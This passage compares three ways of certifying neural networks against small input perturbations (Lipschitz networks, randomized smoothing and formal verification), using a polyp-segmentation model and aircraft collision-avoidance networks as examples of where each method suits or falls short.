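Lipschitz networks suit systems that must certify every answer in real time, provided that the developer can design and train the network. But their guarantees can still be too weak. Massena and colleagues trained one to mark polyps in images from inside the bowel. It takes about 0.05 seconds per image, which is fast enough to assist during a procedure, but at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that it will miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

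Smoothing suits large existing models, and models whose weights are unavailable, when there is time to run the model thousands of times for each decision. It is the strongest choice for ℓ2 changes to full-sized photographs, but a poor one for small devices, and for large pictures when the threat is a slight change to every pixel.

Verification suits small networks that engineers can check before deployment, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the 2026 competition. The winning verifier settled every case for those networks. Verification can handle any region that can be written as constraints on the inputs, such as a range of speeds and distances, whereas the other two approaches certify a ball around one input. It is also the only approach of the three that can return a counterexample, which gives the engineers a specific failure to correct.
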